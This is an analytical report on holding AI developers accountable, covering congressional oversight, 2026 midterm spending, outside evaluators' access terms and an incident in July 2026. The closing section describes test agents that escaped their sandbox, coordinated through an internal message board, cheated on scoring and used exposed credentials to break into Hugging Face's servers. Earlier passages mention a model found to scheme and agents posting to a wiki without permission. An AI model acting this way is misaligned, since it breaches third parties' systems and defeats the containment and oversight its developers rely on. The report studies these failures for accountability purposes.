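The US Congress once had its own office for judging difficult technical claims, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1988 the office examined President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. It concluded that the shield's software had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The Pentagon, which was developing the shield, had little incentive to volunteer that conclusion.

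Republicans stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after they won control of Congress. It cost about $22 million a year, and critics complained that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

Two older bodies took over parts of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains policy options. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, began experimenting with technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The team has grown to more than 100 people, but it covers subjects from vaccines to nuclear waste and does not routinely test frontier models. Congress depends for that kind of evidence on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an executive branch body, or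 on the companies and their critics.

Foundations also pay for technologists to spend a year or so in congressional offices. This helps offices that could not otherwise afford technologists, but it gives donors some influence over which experts legislators hear. Politico raised this concern in 2023 about AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risk from AI.

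Since 1989, Britain's parliament has had an Office of Science and Technology that mainly writes short briefings, and the European Parliament has a panel that commissions longer studies. Australia's parliament relies on researchers in its library and on the witnesses its committees call. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of a government department, and Services Australia had not consulted it about the Medicare breach when the minister's office asked on 19 September. The office's text message suggested contacting the institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

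### What voters think

Polls in several countries find that people are more worried than hopeful about AI. In Australia, a JWS Research survey in August 2026 found that 44 per cent of people saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent unsure. Politico obtained the survey, and The Straits Times cited its figures. The survey was taken before Australians learned about the Medicare breach, so the breach cannot explain the results.

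American surveys show more clearly how the public differs from specialists. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 per cent of the public.

In 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. However, the question mentioned no drawback to the rules except slower development. It also combined safety with data security, so the majority could include both people worried about identity theft and people worried about human extinction.

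In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports another exit poll, in which 56 per cent considered AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, but does not name the pollster. The question also combined two subjects, and people tend to rate an issue as more important when asked about it directly than when they have to name their main concerns unprompted.

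### What the midterms show

AI money was unusually prominent in the campaign. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light federal regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Amodei, favors stricter rules.

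| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates for Congress backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Won, in NDTV Profit's early count** | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future appears to have done better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the candidate it backed most heavily in the general election was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. The network and a closely linked super PAC spent between $4 million and $5 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

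White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and combined the two industries. The side the industries backed lost nine of the twelve races called by the morning after the election. But the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat one Democrat, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, so the money lost is probably better evidence about crypto than about AI.

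The clearest contest over AI regulation was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House. Three races with different opponents and local issues can't show whether regulating AI wins votes.

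Opposition to data centres is better documented. Chow found that it helped shape several important races, and Miller and colleagues describe Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won after campaigning on unease about the facilities. But a voter who objects to a data centre near home may have no opinion on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Republicans also faced other disadvantages. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters.

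The super PACs' behaviour is somewhat better evidence that politicians and donors thought AI had become unpopular. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they changed tactics before the election in response to hostility from both parties. Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely withdrew direct support from candidates in most general-election races. Brockman pulled out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future's network in September.

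The election shows that many Americans distrust AI and that candidates could use this distrust without obvious harm to themselves. Voters did not vote on any developer's claim about catastrophic risk, so the result does not show that they rejected one.

### Alarm, party interest and the people at risk

Many engineers and some regulators reasonably prefer to keep politicians away from such claims. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, yet it dominated the Australian news because Medicare is a trusted institution. A laboratory finding that a model gave dangerous advice on pathogens might attract far less attention because it would have no victim or famous target.

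Voters may also give politicians poor incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, a legislator gains little by preventing a catastrophe, because voters don't see the harm that was avoided.

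Party interest can distort judgement further. Committee chairs choose whom to question, and members who have no plan to pass a law can use a hearing to produce campaign material. People with a stake in AI developers, including executives and investors, also help pay for the elections that decide which members of Congress will oversee those developers. They do so through political groups such as Leading the Future and Public First, which disagree about regulation.

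Defenders of political control reply that deciding how much danger is acceptable is not a technical task. They argue that an expert may be able to estimate the chance that a safeguard fails, but that expertise does not entitle anyone to accept that chance on behalf of millions of other people. Nor can the public vote out an evaluator or a chief executive who accepts too much risk. Altman conceded part of this when he told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

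This reply is persuasive on who should decide what risk is acceptable, but it gives no reason to think that legislators can tell whether a developer's estimate of the risk is right. Without a reliable estimate, they may accept a danger they would otherwise have refused, or reject a negligible one. Legislators could correct some of this by employing more technical staff, though making them less partisan would be harder.

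Politicians answer to voters in their own country, who are only some of the people at risk. Australians can vote out the members of the committee that questioned Kwon, but they can't vote for the US Congress, even though a catastrophe caused by an American model could kill them too. Australia's parliament can make incident reporting a condition of doing business in the country, but to stop an OpenAI training run in the United States, it would have to persuade the company or the American authorities.

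## Professional accountability: evaluators, auditors and fellow researchers

No member of the Australian committee could check Anthropic's search of its transcripts, but an engineer with access to them could have repeated the search. Professional accountability depends on checks by people who know the work well enough to see where it could have gone wrong.

### What makes a profession, and what AI research lacks

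Doctors must pass exams and work under supervision before they can treat patients alone. A code of conduct binds all of them, whether or not they belong to a professional association. Colleagues review their work, for instance when a hospital looks into an unexpected death. A tribunal can end a doctor's career. In Britain, a doctor it strikes off the medical register can no longer legally practise.

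Engineering has similar institutions. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineers had accepted a design change that doubled the load on a critical connection, and nobody had recalculated whether it would hold. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible. It could do so without a criminal conviction or a lawsuit by a victim.

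AI research has no entry requirement, and some of the best-known researchers at AI developers have no degree in the subject. American states offered a licensing exam for software engineers from 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the examiners dropped it in 2019.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, has a professional code that tells its members to avoid harm and to take extraordinary care with machine learning systems. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but nobody has to be a member to work at an AI developer. Some of the field's newest codes apply to models instead of people. In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code that forbids its models to resist shutdown or to hide their reasoning from human auditors.

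Peer review is well established for academic papers. Conferences send submissions to anonymous referees, and some can refer a paper for ethical review. But referees judge only the paper, and a developer can release a model without publishing one. Companies post system cards on their own websites without peer review.

No tribunal can bar anyone from AI research. An employer can dismiss a researcher who misreports a safety test, but a competitor can hire the same person the next day.

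Licensing AI researchers might not change much by itself. Many American states let manufacturers employ unlicensed engineers, on the theory that the company answers for the product. A similar exemption for AI would cover nearly everyone who works for a developer.

### The terms on which evaluators work

The field has no profession of evaluators, but developers invite a few specialist organisations to test their models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' safety arguments. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

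Developers decide whether to invite outside evaluators. METR's staff tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in 2023, when they were still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC said at the time that it would need to test the final version, and do some of its own training on the model, before it could reliably judge the dangers. The same statement describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and says METR had no formal arrangements that guaranteed it access.

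METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. So a developer that dislikes METR's conclusions has no fee to cut, but it can decline to invite METR back. The same page lists six joint projects with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, four of which concern Anthropic alone. An evaluator that depends on invitations will learn most about the companies most willing to be examined, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

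Evaluators often have little time. METR noted in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short period and with only simple tools. If a team fails to make a model misbehave in three weeks, the result is some evidence about the model, but it may reflect the time limit more.

Evaluators have usually needed the developer's agreement to publish. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR could not publish it without their approval. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the report had left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not check that, but they could see what kind of material was missing. OpenAI has since published more about the confidentiality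 and publication terms it agrees with outside testers.

The developer decides how to respond to a bad finding. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic reported the advice in its system card, said it had since largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. The finding seems to have been useful, but Anthropic decided whether the fix was good enough, and the public learned about Apollo's advice because Anthropic chose to publish it.

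Testing a model just before release also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual.

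### METR's review of a sabotage report

METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report shows how thoroughly an invited evaluator could check a developer's claims at that time. Anthropic had claimed a very low but not completely negligible risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would take harmful actions of their own accord that contributed to a later catastrophe. It asked METR whether the evidence supported this.

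Anthropic gave METR three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers would know which conclusions they could not check.

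METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk. It could also comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. Since METR had seen the redacted text, its opinion carried more weight than Anthropic's assurance that nothing important was missing.

The review does fairly well on the seven-element test from the beginning of this report. Anthropic had to justify its conduct, its staff answered questions, and METR published a verdict. The review is weaker on obligation, which Anthropic had taken on voluntarily, and on consequences. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May, five months earlier, so an unfavourable verdict could have embarrassed the company but not delayed the release.

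Another limit of the review matters more for catastrophic risk. METR was criticising a case that Anthropic had written, which is easier than building one from scratch. A reviewer in that position can spot a bad argument or a missing step, but is less likely to notice a danger the company never thought of or a test result nobody included.

METR has since repeated the exercise. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a version of the report with five passages the public had not seen, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

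### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes turning such reviews into a regular system. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing. In the paper's definition, a frontier AI auditor is an outsider who does two jobs: checking thoroughly whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and judging its models and practices by the standards that apply to them. Both jobs require extensive access to confidential information, under arrangements that keep it from leaking.

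Under this definition, an outsider who tests a public chatbot is not an auditor, because they lack the required access. Neither is someone who measures a model's abilities without checking what the company said about them. The definition also covers practices, so an auditor must examine how the company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety.

Audits can give very different degrees of confidence, so the proposal sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

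| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Assesses mainly a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
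| **AAL-3** | Takes still less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Checks enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Readers who know an audit's level can tell how much they still have to trust the company. People often miss this difference because they treat "independently tested" as a single status. At AAL-1, an auditor can find honest mistakes but would probably not catch a company that withheld a damaging result. By this measure, the best outside evaluations of early 2026 still required a good deal of trust in the company.

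Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire, because developers keep changing their models. They say auditors should state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when those assumptions no longer hold.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would set standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, impose a waiting period on moves between auditing and industry in either direction, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. Shopping for auditors could greatly increase the chance of an undeserved clean report. Suppose five competent auditors each have a one in five chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one at random has a 20 per cent chance of an undeserved clean report. If it can hire all five and publish only the best result, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about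 67 per cent.

Auditors also need oversight. The proposal recommends an accreditation programme and a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies after the energy trader Enron collapsed. If the new body could revoke accreditation, it could discipline AI auditors. The researchers who build the models would still have no equivalent body.

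### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

Nine days after Amodei's announcement, the governance research institute GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which set out what such an arrangement should involve. The paper recommends that evaluators work inside the company continuously, report in detail at least once a quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They should examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

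Anthropic first named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the evaluation work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

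The more important agreement followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received Anthropic computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture remain off limits.

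METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. These terms were probably hard to win. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

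Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio does and won't need permission to publish.

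OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme involves four organisations, each with a different agreement.

| Evaluator and host | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
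| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | An assessment within agreed limits |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own report, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
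| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the longest of the announced stays at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. They can study code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

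OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee reveals something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused, which warns the public but tells them little about what the employee revealed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff, each of whom OpenAI had to approve, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will work without payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

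Altman had promised "employee-like access", so critics noticed the difference. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the evaluators investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

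In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi, a friendlier critic, calls the four organisations good choices but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This omission matters more than the lack of Slack access, because it leaves the company's conduct largely unexamined.

Some of the agreements therefore create accountability, while others are closer to consultancy. METR is clearly a forum at Anthropic, and its position seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. Apollo also qualifies as a forum at OpenAI, but more narrowly. Goodfire's work is mostly consultancy, and so is SecureBio's until it can publish without permission. Transluce is harder to classify. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can halt a release, but it can't tell the public about any danger it finds in a model that OpenAI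 uses only internally.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of banking regulators, who station inspectors permanently in large banks. But a bank cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that an embedded evaluator can ask, warn and publish but cannot stop anything.

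### What an individual researcher can do

Evaluators rely heavily on a developer's employees, who know which results worried them and which tests the company never ran. In medicine, speaking up about such concerns is a duty. The British medical regulator's guidance requires doctors to act when they believe patients are at risk, and a doctor who keeps quiet can be brought before a tribunal.

Under the ACM's code, computing professionals should also report signs of danger, and consider going outside the organisation if its leaders do nothing. But researchers lose nothing by ignoring this advice and may break a confidentiality agreement by following it, so their incentives are roughly the reverse of a doctor's.

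California's frontier AI Act lets employees sue over retaliation, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents and they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The Act also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its list of who may receive a report covers only the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act, which leaves out embedded evaluators and journalists.

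Company policies can fill part of the gap. In January, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged OpenAI's policy to be the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. But the policy only helps if staff use it, and OpenAI has since given them a reason for caution by dismissing three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. They were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, OpenAI staff may well think of them before answering an Apollo evaluator's informal questions.

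One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate for access Altman had already publicly promised. According to thezvi, who quotes him, nobody had a good answer. All three have reason to resent OpenAI, but they also know better than most people where it keeps its records. They believe the terms OpenAI agreed with its evaluators make it easy for the company to hide things.

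Researchers who resign can speak more freely unless they have signed away the right. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. After journalists reported the practice, OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from the promise. This is probably the clearest concrete change that a departure has brought about, although it concerned the right to speak about safety rather than safety itself.

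Other results are harder to trace, and no resignation is known to have stopped a release. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned the same month and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks later, though it may already have planned to. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives", days before Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Amodei could hardly have written it from scratch in those few days, but the resignation may have made publishing it more urgent.

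Resigning also harms the people left behind, since the company loses someone who would have objected next time. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Stress-Testing Team at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent and says that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. METR read his team's draft critique when it reviewed the sabotage report. A critic who stays can give an outside evaluator material that a former employee no longer has, as long as the company tolerates the critic.

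Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI developers need something like the cord above Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the line without being punished. They propose that before making an important decision, developers record every challenge to it. Developers would then publish whether the decision changed, but withhold the challenger's name from the public. This would let a junior researcher object without becoming publicly known or losing their job.

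### Are the evaluators too close to the developers?

Evaluators and developers are linked by past jobs, funding and shared beliefs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Balesni worked at Apollo before joining OpenAI. Apollo has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped to write the auditing proposal, which would increase demand for their services. Many of these people also believe that advanced AI is coming soon, may be catastrophic, and is best handled by careful people working near those who build it.

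This doesn't make them lenient. Apollo advised against releasing a version of Claude, and Transluce volunteered that it lacked the access Altman had promised. People who take catastrophic risk seriously may even be stricter than others about testing for it.

A shared outlook can still lead evaluators and developers to overlook the same things. If a developer's team and an evaluator each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain danger, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If they trained in the same places, read the same papers and rely on the same methods, that figure could be close to 20 per cent. The evaluation would then increase confidence while catching almost nothing the developer had missed. Shared assumptions may also affect which questions evaluators ask. They tend to ask whether a model is safe enough to release, and seldom whether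 anyone should be building it.

The usual defence of recruiting auditors from such a small field is that few other people are competent, and this is partly right. An accountant or a retired judge could not tell whether a training run had rewarded a model for deception. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have all agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and METR is already working inside two of them. Government institutes have some of the necessary staff, but they also recruit from this field.

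Bringing in outsiders from business would not necessarily help either. Accenture is not part of the AI safety research community, but it sells services alongside Anthropic. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shows the risk of such commercial ties. It kept a large team permanently in Enron's offices, and in 2000 it earned $27 million from the company for consulting and $25 million for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

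The shortage of experts explains why METR and Apollo do this work, but not why the developers should choose them, approve their staff and set their terms. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this control matters. Factories there had to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was well above it. For some of the factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

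The experiment drew on the same pool of auditors for both systems, so a difference in competence cannot explain the result. Checking an audit would be harder in AI. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a measurement at a chimney, but a second team would need the same access and comparable skill to repeat METR's work at Anthropic.

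## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, forum by forum

METR had much less access in August 2026, when OpenAI let it study how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The EU AI Office, members of Congress and a UN panel also took up the case, so we can compare how different forums dealt with the same event.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that its public models have, because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a test environment cut off from the internet.

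Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents began leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. The agents also got onto the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems, run their own code on 41 servers and copy four private code repositories.

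Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this. Most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject such answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

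An unreleased research model carried out about 95 per cent of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but it disproved a claim about safeguards, because OpenAI had relied on its test environment to contain models it was testing for dangerous abilities.

### From May to November

The dates up to 20 July come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column counts from 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

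| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | −70 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time a team at OpenAI notices some of the activity | −56 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they advise that the test need not stop | −24 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | −16 |
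| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests | −14 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | −13 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | −10 to −8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | −5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | −1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 0 |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI | 20 |
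| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 36 |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | 50 |
| 21 September | A UN scientific panel publishes a brief | 62 |
| 14 October | The press reports an EU inquiry | 85 |
| 6 November | The EU AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions | 108 |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five developers, partly over unauthorised access to computers | 114 |

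### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's employees had the first chance to stop the agents, and some saw what was happening well before the attack. On 27 June the staff on call traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff advised that the run could continue, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The agents' heavy use of the service then made it crash on 4 July. The staff who investigated found that agents had gained administrator access, so they rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. This is a good example of the problem of many hands. One team had seen the agents communicating in May, and the staff on call had seen it again in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling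 the July problem did not know about the first board or understand why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these early signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had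 taken the same ones. Without Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI might have taken longer to work out what its agents had done.

OpenAI then quickly stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. It also changed its rule for handling alerts. Staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas in June the staff on call had needed a reason to stop the test.

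OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved that monitoring by studying this incident, so the claim is little evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee are both part of the process that reviewed the investigation and the fixes. The committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders don't know whether any director asked why the test had continued in June. OpenAI's report calls the people who gave that advice "on-call response staff" and doesn't name them. Omitting the names is reasonable in a public document, but it means readers can't tell whether anyone had to justify the advice to a superior.

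### The EU AI Office and models under test

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express, 31 July) reported that OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public. But OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission could not have had much more than a day's notice.

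The Commission has also looked into an earlier incident. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents reached a wiki used by German software developers. They were allowed to read it but not to post, but they posted about 18,000 messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The public learned of this in September. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, but it is unclear when.

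On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the story, the companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, as did the questions the office had sent to about ten companies in August, and they may well be the same requests. If so, the office's first known formal questions about the incidents themselves came on 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's announcement.

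ECO reports that in November the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. The office was still finding out what had happened and had not yet addressed whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June. It had judged the voluntary documents inadequate, but that judgement concerned OpenAI's paperwork, not its conduct. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

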